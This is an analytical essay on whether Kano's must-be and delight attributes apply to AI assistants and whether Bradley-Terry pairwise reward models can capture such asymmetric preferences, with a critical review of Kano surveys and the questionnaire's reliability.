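# Asymmetric preferences and the limits of pairwise reward modeling

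## Must-be and delight attributes, and how reward models learn from comparisons

Research on product quality distinguishes must-be attributes, which people take for granted, from delight attributes, which please them. Brakes are a must-be attribute because good ones do little to make a driver happy with a car, while poor ones make the driver very unhappy. An unexpected convenience is a delight attribute because it can please a driver who would never have missed it. The distinction matters for AI assistants because developers train many of them on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and condense those judgements into one numerical score per answer. Such a score may not be able to distinguish the two kinds of attribute.

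Suppose a doctoral student asks an assistant to summarize the literature on sleep loss and memory, and the answer cites ten papers. Either all ten exist, or the assistant invented some of them. Separately, the summary may be plain, covering the findings competently, or unusually insightful, pointing out, for instance, that two camps disagree only because they test memory after different delays. There are four possible answers: real and plain, real and insightful, invented and plain, and invented and insightful. Real citations seem to be a must-be attribute and insight a delight attribute, though nothing so far establishes this.

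### From job satisfaction to product quality

The idea comes from the two-factor theory of job satisfaction, which the American psychologist Frederick Herzberg proposed in 1959. The theory holds that different kinds of things satisfy and dissatisfy people in a job. Achievement, recognition and interesting work satisfy people, and Herzberg called them motivators. In Herzberg's account, salary, supervision and company policy are "hygiene" factors, which cause dissatisfaction when they are bad but only prevent it when they are good.

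*One More Time* (Herzberg, 1968) pooled 12 investigations in which 1,685 employees, including nurses, food handlers and Hungarian engineers, recalled events at work that had left them extremely satisfied or extremely dissatisfied. Motivators made up 81% of the factors behind satisfaction, and hygiene factors made up 69% of those behind dissatisfaction. This is a strong tendency but not a clean division, since motivators made up nearly a third of the factors behind dissatisfaction. Critics also argued that asking people for memorable good and bad episodes produces the split by itself. In 1973, George Hines collected ratings of 12 job factors from managers and salaried employees in New Zealand. Those with high job satisfaction ranked supervision and personal relationships highly, which the theory does not predict.

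The Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano applied the idea to products. In *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984) proposed that each attribute of a product has its own satisfaction curve, and they tested this in consumer surveys about television sets and table clocks. They were arguing against the prevailing one-dimensional view, in which satisfaction simply rises with delivery. In the diagram of these curves, the horizontal axis shows how fully the product delivers the attribute, and the vertical axis shows how satisfied the customer is. The neutral point, where the customer is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, is halfway up the vertical axis.

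*Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (Berger, Blauth and colleagues, 1993) explains the curves using parts of a car. The table uses its examples for the first four categories. The example for the reverse category and everything in the last column are illustrative guesses.

| Category | Poor or no delivery | Full delivery | In a car | In the literature summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
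| Must-be | Dissatisfied | Neutral | Brakes | Citations of papers that exist |
| Performance (Kano's "one-dimensional") | Dissatisfied | Satisfied | Gas mileage | Coverage of the relevant papers |
| Delight (Kano's "attractive") | Neutral | Satisfied | Radio antenna that retracts by itself | Unusual insight |
| Indifferent | Neutral | Neutral | Cigarette lighter | Order of the reference list |
| Reverse | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | A gadget the driver finds a nuisance | Compliments on the question |

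The must-be curve rises steeply out of dissatisfaction and levels off near the neutral point without crossing it. The delight curve stays at the neutral level while delivery is poor, then climbs. The performance attribute is a straight diagonal between them that passes through the neutral point. Christopher Bolster observes in the same compendium that this attribute has no direct counterpart in Herzberg's theory. Berger and colleagues conclude that once a must-be attribute is satisfactory, improving it further gains little compared with improving a performance or delight attribute.

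Much of this picture is assumed rather than measured. Berger and colleagues call the curves roughly sketched. The questionnaire behind them asks only how people would feel with a feature and without it, which gives two end points but not the shape of the curve between them. Fred Pouliot, another contributor to the compendium, tried to derive the curves from the questionnaire's scoring, but he got the steep bend only by assuming that "like" means infinite delight.

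Even the end points are debatable. The 1984 definition, as quoted in the market research magazine Quirk's, describes attractive elements as ones that "when not fulfilled are acceptable", but a person can find something acceptable and still be slightly disappointed by it.

### Four claims about asymmetry

The claim that people's preferences are asymmetric has at least four meanings, and a person can accept any one while rejecting the others.

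The mildest claim is that the neutral point falls at different levels of delivery for different attributes. Let x be the degree of delivery, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and suppose the student's satisfaction with the citations is 2(x − 1) and satisfaction with the insight is 2x. Both are straight lines with the same slope, so an equal shortfall in either attribute lowers satisfaction by the same amount. But satisfaction with the citations rises from −2 to 0, reaching neutral only when every cited paper exists, while satisfaction with the insight rises from 0 to 2. That difference alone makes real citations a must-be attribute and insight a delight attribute.

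Curvature is the further claim that the same improvement is worth more at some levels of delivery than at others. Suppose satisfaction with the citations is −(1 − x)², where x is the share of cited papers that are real. This curve has the general shape Kano drew, and going from five real papers out of ten to six adds 0.09, while going from nine to ten adds 0.01. Many academics would probably say the reverse, that the first invented paper accounts for most of the lost satisfaction because it makes the reader doubt the other nine. Their curve also stays below the neutral point until delivery is perfect, as a must-be curve should, but it bends the other way, so the must-be label does not determine the curve's shape.

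Loss aversion is the claim that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of prospect theory, their account of decisions under risk. In its simplest form, a gain of size z has the value z and a loss of size z has the value −λz, where λ (lambda) is the loss aversion coefficient. With λ = 2, it takes a gain of two units to make up for a loss of one. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extends the idea to ordinary consumer choice, which is the relevant version here because reading a literature summary is not a gamble. In this version, people judge options against a reference level, and changing that level can reverse their preferences. For a student who has come to expect real citations, the reference level is a summary in which all the citations are real, and the student experiences anything less as a loss.

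Estimates of λ vary considerably. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) gives 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate and 1.31 for a 2018 meta-analysis of 17 studies of financial lotteries. It also gives 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, for brand choice, which is closer to judging a product. Those two figures come from *A Meta-analysis of Loss Aversion in Product Choice* (2014) by Neumann and Böckenholt, who covered 33 studies and stress that the effect differs substantially between research contexts.

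Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general principle. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that scientists still believe in it despite evidence to the contrary. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, reply that loss aversion exists but its strength depends on circumstances. They draw on five samples totaling 17,720 participants. The meta-analyses do find loss aversion on average, but they offer little help with the literature summary. The coefficient λ compares losses and gains of equal size, and we have no common unit for comparing an invented paper with a good insight. A λ of 2 also doesn't make something a must-be attribute, because it can apply just as well to gas mileage, which satisfies drivers when it is good.

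The strongest claim is that other strengths can't make up for certain failures. A loss-averse student would still prefer a summary with invented citations if it were insightful enough. A student who follows a veto rule rejects any summary that cites an invented paper, however insightful, and weighs insight only among the remaining summaries. The two students can therefore differ when they choose between an insightful summary with invented citations and a plain one with real citations. The student with the veto rule always picks the plain one, while a student who trades one attribute against the other could pick either.

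Kano's diagram plots one attribute at a time, so it has no rule for combining them and doesn't show whether failure on one is a veto or can be offset by others. Many must-be failures can probably be offset. For example, a hotel guest who takes clean towels for granted may still leave happy after a missing towel if the room had a fine view.

### From comparisons to a reward model

To train an assistant to give answers people like, developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a numerical score. The reward model stands in for people, who cannot judge every answer the assistant produces in training. Usually, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. The basic version records only this choice, not how much better the chosen answer was or whether either answer was any good.

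To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and list sports rankings among its classic uses. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Taking the logarithm of each strength gives a score r, which may be positive or negative, and the formula becomes:

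P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that an annotator chooses A depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 2 points more than B, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, so annotators should choose A about seven times for each time they choose B. A gap of 4 points gives about 98%.

As Fang and colleagues explain, a reward model learns one shared function that computes r from the text of both the prompt and the answer, so it can score answers that no annotator has seen. Learning a separate score for each answer, as a tennis ranking does for each player, would be useless for an assistant because its answers are mostly new.

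Training adjusts this function until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. For a single comparison the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ]

Developers average this loss over all the comparisons in the data. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down about seven times as hard. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training.

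The reward model then takes the annotators' place. The assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant, since a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the assistant on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

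Whether the assistant learns to avoid invented citations therefore depends on how much they lower the score. Suppose a reward model subtracts 3 points for invented papers and adds 4 for insight. An insightful answer that cites invented papers then scores 1 point more than a plain answer that cites real ones. The formula predicts that annotators prefer the insightful answer 73% of the time, and training favors it. If the deduction is 6 points instead, the plain answer leads by 2 and training favors it.

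The formula does not determine either deduction. It also does not require the score to be a sum of points for separate attributes, so a network could in principle learn to score every answer with an invented citation far below every honest one. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the formula's predictions.

The first question is whether people's satisfaction with AI assistants follows the pattern Kano described for products, in which some attributes only prevent dissatisfaction and others only add satisfaction. The second is whether reward models trained on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula fail to capture this pattern. The answers to both questions could differ among the four claims.

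## Kano surveys of products and AI assistants

Since 2022, several research groups have given users of chatbots and AI research tools versions of Kano's questionnaire. These surveys are the most direct evidence on whether people regard some attributes of an assistant as must-be and others as delights. Much of what they seem to show depends on how the answers are scored.

### Two questions about every feature

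For each feature, respondents say how they would feel with it and how they would feel without it, choosing each time from five answers: they like it, it must be that way, they are neutral, they can live with it or they dislike it. Each pair of answers then falls into one cell of an evaluation table. This is the standard version, which a health-care survey, *Demand analysis of general practice patients for teaching clinic*, also uses, with the category names translated into the terms introduced above:

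| With the feature (down) / without it (across) | Like | Must be | Neutral | Live with | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Like** | Questionable | Delight | Delight | Delight | Performance |
| **Must be** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Neutral** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Live with** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
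| **Dislike** | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Questionable |

Suppose a student is neutral about a summary in which every cited paper exists, and dislikes one with invented papers. These answers fall in the third row and the last column, so real citations are a must-be attribute for that student. "Questionable" covers people who like both situations or dislike both, probably because they misread a question.

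The answer "it must be that way" has little effect on whether a feature is classified as a must-be. Someone who says that citations must be real but can live with invented ones counts as indifferent. Leaving aside the reverse and questionable cells, the table uses only two facts about a person: whether they like having the feature and whether they dislike lacking it. The feature is a performance attribute for people who do both, a delight for those who only like having it, and a must-be for those who only dislike lacking it. People who do neither are indifferent. A student who cares a great deal about real citations might say "I like it" when asked about a summary that has them, and the table would then classify real citations as a performance attribute.

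To get from individuals to a whole sample, researchers usually give the feature whichever category came up most often. *Analysis of care needs for primary caregivers of premature infants at home* calls this the maximum frequency method. It discards a lot, since a feature that 40% of people find delightful and 38% take for granted is simply a delight. Many surveys therefore also report two coefficients:

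Better = (A + O) / (A + O + M + I)

Worse = −(O + M) / (A + O + M + I)

The letters stand for the number of respondents in each category: A for delight (Kano's "attractive"), O for performance ("one-dimensional"), M for must-be and I for indifferent. Suppose 100 students answer the two questions about unusual insight. It is a delight for 45 of them, a performance attribute for 20 and a must-be for 10, and 20 are indifferent. The other 5 give reverse or questionable answers and are excluded. Better is 65/95, or 0.68, so 68% of the remaining students would like having the insight. Worse is −30/95, or −0.32, so 32% would dislike going without it.

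Some researchers classify features by their Better and Worse coefficients instead of by the most frequent category. They plot Better against the size of Worse and divide the plot into four quadrants. A feature with high Better and low Worse, for example, is a delight. *Analysis of Age‐Friendly Service Needs in General Hospital Outpatient Departments* puts the dividing lines at the averages of all the items in the survey, so a feature can change category because the researchers added or dropped another.

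### What Chinese academics want from AI tools

*Beyond writing machines* (Kong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest Kano survey of AI tools. In May 2025 the team interviewed 45 researchers in China about each stage of their work, from finding an idea to publicizing the results. Software grouped similar sentences from the transcripts into topics, two researchers checked the groups, and the team arrived at 15 services that an AI tool might offer. In June it sent a Kano questionnaire about these services to 500 academics, from doctoral candidates to full professors, and kept 412 responses after removing those that were incomplete or took less than five minutes.

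| Service | Better | Worse | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 0.08 | −0.91 | Must-be |
| Citation and reference management | 0.12 | −0.83 | Must-be |
| Plagiarism and ethics check | 0.15 | −0.79 | Must-be |
| Manuscript drafting and polishing | 0.69 | −0.61 | Performance |
| Literature gap identification | 0.65 | −0.64 | Performance |
| Research impact tracking | 0.61 | −0.62 | Performance |
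| Research proposal outlining | 0.59 | −0.58 | Performance |
| Automated data preprocessing | 0.63 | −0.57 | Performance |
| Public outreach summarization | 0.68 | −0.55 | Performance |
| Thematic literature summarization | 0.71 | −0.53 | Performance |
| Statistical interpretation | 0.71 | −0.22 | Delight |
| Key literature discovery | 0.72 | −0.19 | Delight |
| Journal recommendation | 0.81 | −0.15 | Delight |
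| Hypothesis brainstorming | 0.78 | −0.12 | Delight |
| Research promotion | 0.82 | −0.09 | Delight |

The top and bottom of the table look as Kano would have expected. Nine in ten respondents would dislike a tool that didn't protect their data, and hardly any would like one because it did. The pattern is nearly reversed for hypothesis brainstorming, which many would like a tool to offer but few would dislike it for lacking.

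This evidence supports only the mildest of the four claims about asymmetry, that the neutral point falls at different levels of delivery for different attributes. Kong and colleagues write that failures on the must-be services would cause "extreme" dissatisfaction, but a Worse coefficient of −0.91 reflects the share of people who would dislike a service's absence, not how strongly they would dislike it. The questionnaire has no answer stronger than "dislike", so a service whose absence mildly annoyed everybody would score −1. The coefficients therefore can't be used to estimate loss aversion.

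The article also recommends that universities treat data privacy and citation integrity as veto criteria when they buy AI tools. The survey provides no evidence for this policy, though it may be sensible, because respondents considered one service at a time and never had to choose between, say, a secure tool that drafts badly and a less secure one that drafts well.

The article is also inconsistent about which functions it surveyed. It describes three more functions as indifferent, including interface customization and gamification, but the 15 surveyed services all fall into the other three categories. Its plan for developers lists fact-checking support as a must-be attribute, but that is not one of the 15 either. These inconsistencies don't affect the numbers in the table, but they make it harder to know exactly what the respondents saw.

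A more important problem, at least for the literature summary example, is that the article defines the surveyed citation service as formatting citations in a journal's style and checking their metadata. Its sample question is about formatting references automatically. A tool can lack that service without ever inventing a paper. So although the abstract lists citation accuracy as a must-be attribute, the 0.12 and −0.83 don't measure whether academics take real citations for granted. One interviewee did call citation errors "unacceptable", and it would be surprising if most academics disagreed.

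### The same coefficients can describe different populations

Better and Worse each use only one of a person's two answers, so they don't show how people combined them. Literature gap identification is labeled a performance feature, with a Better score of 0.65 and a Worse score of −0.64. These scores don't establish that the typical academic would both like having it and dislike lacking it, although the label suggests this.

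If O is the share of respondents who gave both of those answers, then 0.65 − O see a delight, 0.64 − O see a must-be, and the remaining O − 0.29 are indifferent. None of these shares can be negative, so O can lie anywhere from 0.29 to 0.64. At the upper end, 64% see a performance attribute, 1% see a delight and 35% are indifferent. At the lower end, 29% see a performance attribute, 36% see a delight, 35% see a must-be and nobody is indifferent, so the service would be classified as a delight by most frequent category.

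For the other six performance services, the coefficients also imply only a small minimum share of respondents who hold the performance view, from 17% for proposal outlining to 30% for manuscript drafting. The must-be and delight labels are much better supported, because one coefficient is high and the other low. At least 83% of respondents see data privacy as a must-be (0.91 minus 0.08), and at least 66% see hypothesis brainstorming as a delight. The minimum is 49% for statistical interpretation, the weakest of these eight labels. The dataset that Kong and colleagues published with the article contains the coefficients and labels but not the shares, so it doesn't show where the seven performance services fall within their ranges.

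Chen and Ma (2026) do report the shares, and they found a good deal of disagreement. In *A Study on the Interface Design of Conversational AI Mobile Applications*, they surveyed 158 Chinese adults aged 60 to 69 who used apps such as Doubao and Kimi, after interviewing 12 others of the same age. They too ended up with 15 items, and no category had a majority for any item. The highest share was 47%, for health assessment as a performance attribute.

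| Item | Delight | Performance | Must-be | Indifferent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large text | 21% | 26% | 30% | 23% | Must-be |
| Prominent icon for the AI feature | 26% | 12% | 43% | 19% | Must-be |
| Voice interaction | 16% | 41% | 16% | 26% | Performance |
| Companionable chat | 29% | 26% | 20% | 25% | Delight |
| Asking again when a command is unclear | 31% | 23% | 20% | 27% | Delight |
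| Intuitive navigation | 25% | 9% | 26% | 40% | Indifferent |

Large text is officially classified as a must-be attribute based on the answers of 30% of respondents. For this item, the answers about having and lacking the feature seem to be unrelated. About 47% of respondents would like having large text and 56% would dislike lacking it. If these answers were independent, 26% would be expected to give both, and 26% did. Companionable chat gives almost the same result. For these two features, knowing that someone would enjoy having the feature is almost no help in predicting whether they would miss it. For voice interaction, 41% gave both answers, compared with about a third expected by chance, so the performance label describes a real group of people.

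Some of this spread may be noise, because careless answers also scatter across the table. Chapman and Callegaro (2022), who doubt the method's validity in general, warn that categories may be unreliable in samples of fewer than 200. Chen and Ma also replaced the standard answers "must be" and "like" with "expected" and "satisfied".

Still, other surveys also point to real differences between groups. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Kano Method to Evaluate Features of Chatbot-Based Technological Support*, asked patients recovering from alcohol use disorder, and the companions who support them, about a chatbot to help with recovery. The patients focused on managing their own condition, while the companions put communication and emotional support first. Patients also liked the idea of adjusting the chatbot's personality to their mood, and of letting it update their companions and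 pass on encouragement. Putting each feature in a single category for both groups would obscure a difference that the chatbot's designers need to know about.

Kong and colleagues also report that academics in science and engineering valued automated data preprocessing more than those in the humanities and social sciences did (0.75 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1), and literature summarization less (0.62 against 0.82). Kong and colleagues say they derived these scores from the Better and Worse coefficients, but they don't explain how they turned coefficients that describe a group into scores for individuals, so the direction of these differences is probably more trustworthy than their size.

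### Chatbots before and after ChatGPT

Chatbots that predate today's assistants showed the same pattern of categories. In *A Study on the Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction in AI Chatbot*, Yang (2022) assessed the chatbots then available in South Korea on 14 factors that matter to users of information and communication services. The factors included must-be, performance and delight attributes, and users regarded interaction as a must-be. Dissatisfied users also tended to leave without complaining. If that is still true, a company that relies only on feedback from its remaining users will hear too little about must-be failures.

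ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Young, Lee and Hong (2024), in *User satisfaction with the service quality of ChatGPT*, surveyed 200 people and again found all three categories. They probably ran the survey before 2024, because Lee supervised a master's thesis with almost the same title, *User Satisfaction Research on the Service Quality of ChatGPT* (2023), for a degree awarded in August 2023. If both used the same data, the respondents were judging a product only a few months old.

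Young and colleagues also report that improving the delight attributes had a strong influence on satisfaction, while improving the must-be attributes had a weak one. This finding may do little more than restate Kano's definitions. The article's keywords include the customer satisfaction coefficient, which is another name for Better. Its numerator includes people whose answers classify an attribute as a delight but not those whose answers classify it as a must-be, so must-be attributes will nearly always have the lower coefficient. Testing Kano's theory would require a separate measure of satisfaction.

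The results of these surveys can become outdated because expectations change. Kong and colleagues point out that delights tend to turn into must-be attributes as people get used to them, and they describe their own results as a snapshot. Their respondents answered in June 2025, when a tool that found the key papers on a topic could still be a pleasant surprise. People may well expect this by now.

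### Features of a service and qualities of an answer

Reward models score answers, so people's feelings about the qualities of an answer matter most here, such as whether it is true, admits uncertainty, has the right tone, or refuses a reasonable request. The surveys contain very little about this. All 15 items in Kong and colleagues are services a tool could offer. Most of the 15 in Chen and Ma concern the interface, such as icons, colors and advertisements, or extra functions such as reminders. Perhaps two describe how an assistant behaves in conversation, namely companionable chat and asking for confirmation when a command is ambiguous. Both carry the delight label, but respondents split almost evenly among the four categories on each.

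Data privacy is the clearest must-be attribute in any of these surveys, but whether a company encrypts uploads or trains on them without consent does not affect the text of an answer. An annotator comparing two answers therefore cannot take it into account, and the resulting data contain no information about this kind of privacy for a reward model to learn from.

The Kano questionnaire compares having a feature with not having it, so it doesn't measure how users react when the feature works badly. Academics don't mind a tool that never suggests hypotheses, which is why brainstorming comes out as a delight. They might mind very much if they spent a month on a suggested hypothesis that someone had refuted ten years earlier. With modern assistants, bad performance is a more common disappointment than a missing feature, because they attempt nearly any request. A feature that is a delight compared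 with its absence can therefore be a must-be, or close to one, compared with a confident mistake.

A researcher could ask Kano questions about an assistant's answers, such as "How would you feel if the assistant told you when it was unsure?" and "How would you feel if it didn't?" Another pair could ask about invented papers. Respondents would still be imagining their reactions, though. Kong and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They suspect that some academics praise hypothesis brainstorming to look innovative, then use the tool mainly to polish their prose. In *Beyond Kano*, Nyamsuren and Geum avoid the problem by using online reviews to sort attributes.

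In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how well people's stated priorities predict their ratings of actual answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as factuality, safety and creativity, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. PRISM was not a Kano survey, because nobody asked the participants how they would feel if an attribute were missing.

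The link was partial. Participants who gave an attribute high priority favored models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the text measures the researchers had designed for that attribute. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the initial survey hadn't mentioned, were at least as closely related to the ratings as those measures. The measures may be part of the problem, since a computer can't easily measure how factual a text is, and Chen and colleagues avoid concluding that people lack insight into their own preferences. Concrete statements matched the ratings better. Participants who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation. A Kano question about something as specific as length might therefore predict ratings better than one about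 accuracy in general.

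## How reliable the Kano questionnaire is

The Kano surveys of AI tools use the same questionnaire, which some survey researchers consider badly designed. In *Kano Analysis*, Chapman and Callegaro tested it at Google by asking 10,638 people about future phones through Google Surveys, the company's online polling service. They chose a touch screen as a likely must-be attribute, a higher-resolution camera as a likely performance attribute, and cable-free charging from light and motion as a likely delight.

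### Asking the same question twice

In one version of the survey, 1,501 people answered the question about cable-free charging twice, a few seconds apart. About 83% repeated their answer, but the rate varied widely depending on their first answer. Of the people who first chose "I like it", 91% chose it again. Of those who first chose "I expect it" (the phone survey's wording for "it must be that way"), only 39% chose it again, and 40% switched to "I like it".

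The 83% overstates the questionnaire's reliability, because most people liked the idea and many answers would have matched by chance. Chapman and Callegaro therefore also calculated an adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.61. When they turned the answers into numbers, the correlation between the first and second rounds was 0.735. By the standard they apply, a good survey question reaches at least 0.80 and a poor one falls below 0.70.

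The 39% comes from very few people. The published percentages imply that only 74 of the 1,501 first chose "I expect it", which makes sense, since hardly anyone expects a phone to charge itself from light and motion. Of these, 29 (39%) repeated the answer and 30 switched to "I like it", while 25 people switched from "I like it" to "I expect it". After all the changes, the number who expected the feature fell from 74 to 65, and the number who liked it fell from 1,045 to 1,040. The totals, which researchers use to classify a feature, therefore barely changed even though individuals switched answers.

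### From "I expect it" to "I like it"

The switch matters because it changes the feature's category in the evaluation table, even though the person may want exactly what he or she wanted before. The feature moves from must-be to performance for someone who would dislike lacking it, and from indifferent to delight for someone who would be neutral or could live without it.

The switch raises the Better coefficient but doesn't change Worse, which depends only on the answer about lacking the feature. A survey whose respondents confuse the two answers can therefore still show which features people would hate to lose. But it is a poor guide to whether having a feature pleases them, which is all that distinguishes a must-be attribute from a performance attribute.

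Chapman and Callegaro warn that the touch screen's classification could change for this reason. About 69% of respondents said they expected a touch screen, and 60% fell into the must-be category. If 40% of the must-be group switched to "I like it", the must-be share would drop to 36% and the performance share would rise from 19% to 43%.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Nobody answered the touch screen question twice. People who expect a touch screen are describing phones they already know, whereas some of those who expected cable-free charging may have misread the question or clicked too quickly. The calculation also ignores switches in the other direction, which offset most of the losses in the charging question.

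### Overlapping answers and imagined absences

People may waver because the answers don't exclude each other. Chapman and Callegaro imagine a faster cable for the iPad. The same person could like its speed, expect it because Apple often makes such changes, feel neutral because it has pros and cons, tolerate it because new cables are for sale, and dislike having to switch. The questionnaire allows only one answer. Grapentine, a market researcher writing in Quirk's, points out that people can dislike something and still live with it. This overlap affects Worse, which counts those people only if they choose "dislike".

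In two of the seven versions of the phone survey, respondents could tick several answers. People who ticked "like" were less likely to tick "expect". Chapman and Callegaro count this as evidence against Kano's theory, but Kano's categories only require that expecting something and liking it are different reactions. The result is a problem for a later scoring guide, which places all five answers on one line with "must be" just below "like". Every other pair of answers also correlated negatively, and people who tick a single box out of habit would produce that pattern whatever they felt.

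Chapman and Callegaro then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain many correlated answers. A single dimension explained 26% of the variance, and two explained 52%. One of the two was almost identical to the answer "like" and the other to "dislike", and the correlation between them was only 0.27. This counts against any scoring rule that treats the five answers as one scale, but it fits the idea Kano took from Herzberg that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are not simply opposites. I would not rely heavily on the result for either conclusion, since a "dimension" that consists of one answer out of five is weak evidence about psychology.

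The question about absence may be the hardest to answer. People have to imagine lacking something they may never have had, and Chapman and Callegaro note that there is almost no way to check such an answer. "Absence" can also mean either that a feature is missing or that it works poorly. Grapentine describes a test by Josip Mikulić and Darko Prebežac, who asked about mobile banking in both ways. When they asked how people would feel with and without the service, 59% of the answers classified it as a delight. When they asked about a service that works very well and one that works very poorly, only 22% did. Hypothesis brainstorming might also lose its delight label if the questions were reworded this way.

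People who take a feature for granted have no feeling about its presence but dislike its absence. Most drivers feel this way about brakes. One of Grapentine's objections is that this combination is nonsensical, which seems mistaken.

The answer options affect the results as much as the question does. In *Comparing the Questionnaires for Classifying Quality Attributes in the Kano Model*, Kim, Song and Park (2013) surveyed Korean students about 23 attributes of televisions. Protection against explosions, protection against falls and good reception were must-be attributes when students chose from the standard answers, but performance attributes when other students answered on a scale from satisfied to dissatisfied. In *An Empirical Comparative Analysis Between Kano and Improved Kano Methods*, Yoon and Lee found a larger effect for 23 university services. With the standard answers, six services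 were must-be attributes. When the choices were satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied, none were, and 21 were performance attributes.

So the must-be category seems to depend on giving people a way to say that they take a feature for granted. If "satisfied" is the only positive answer, they choose it even for a television that doesn't explode. The standard wording may bring out a real difference that the satisfaction scale hides, or it may hide some satisfaction that people do feel when a basic need is met. These surveys can't show which is true, so there is some doubt about even the mildest claim of asymmetry, which is about where the neutral point falls.

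### How many people a category describes

Two of the three phone features came out as Chapman and Callegaro had predicted. The coefficients in the table follow from their published shares, which leave a few percent for reverse and questionable answers:

| Feature | Delight | Performance | Must-be | Indifferent | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch screen | 5% | 19% | 60% | 11% | 0.26 | −0.83 |
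| Higher-resolution camera | 31% | 23% | 16% | 24% | 0.57 | −0.41 |
| Cable-free charging | 57% | 9% | 2% | 22% | 0.73 | −0.12 |

The camera was the exception. Delight was its most frequent category in all five samples of about 1,500 people, so the result replicates well, but only 28% to 33% of respondents in each sample fell into that category. Chapman and Callegaro suspect that Kano's categories don't suit technology products. Buyers assume that each new phone will have a better camera, so they may both expect the improvement and be attracted by it. Users of AI assistants, which improve faster than cameras, may well feel the same.

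The shares also show that the two answers are nearly unrelated. If liking the better camera were unrelated to disliking its absence, 23% of respondents with usable answers would do both, and 24% did. For the other two features, the actual share is also within about a point of the share expected by chance. Careless answers may explain some of this, since they weaken any relationship. Still, sorting these respondents into four categories adds almost no information beyond the two coefficients.

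Chapman and Callegaro tested how large a survey needs to be by drawing 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes from their data. They wanted a feature to fall in its usual category at least 80% of the time. With samples of 10, the touch screen and cable-free charging did so 94% of the time, but the camera did so only 50% of the time. The camera's rate rose to 77% with samples of 100 and 85% with samples of 200.

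The recommended minimum of 200 respondents is therefore based on the camera alone. The number needed depends on the gap between the two most frequent categories, which was about 6 percentage points for the camera. With a gap of 2 points, a survey would need roughly 1,000 respondents to meet the same standard. A survey of many features is also more likely to misclassify at least one.

### Comparing the questionnaire with other methods

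A questionnaire can give stable results and still be wrong. One check is to explain the categories to people and let them classify the attributes themselves. MacDonald and colleagues did this in 2006 and, according to Grapentine, concluded that the questionnaire does not classify attributes as individuals would. They also tried four versions of the answer options and found that how often people chose the middle of the scale varied between versions.

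Later comparisons were more favorable to the questionnaire. Kim and colleagues had students who had taken a class on Kano's model classify the television attributes directly. For 20 of the 23 attributes, their categories matched those from the questionnaire, which other students had filled in. This count accepts a match with either of two nearly tied categories. Without that allowance, it falls to 16.

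Yoon and Lee checked the questionnaire against the judgments of two small groups of students. A focus group classified the university services, and so did a second group of 11 students, who learned Kano's model, discussed their disagreements and then classified the services again. The questionnaire agreed with the focus group on 83% of the services and with the second group on 87%. The two groups agreed with each other on only 70%.

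When 110 other students classified the services directly in a survey, agreement with the questionnaire dropped to 52%. These students called 15 of the 23 services must-be attributes, and Yoon and Lee suspect that many of them didn't understand the categories. If so, a mismatch like the one MacDonald and colleagues found may be partly due to direct classification. And agreement shows only that the questionnaire recovers what people mean by Kano's categories, not that must-be failures make them less satisfied.

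Other researchers found less agreement. Witell and Löfgren (2007), in *Classification of quality attributes*, compared four approaches using 430 people's views of an online service and found that the categories depended on the approach. Yoon and Lee report that the standard questionnaire matched direct classification and a three-answer version on only about 20% of the items in that study. Comparisons with regressions on satisfaction ratings have also given inconsistent results.

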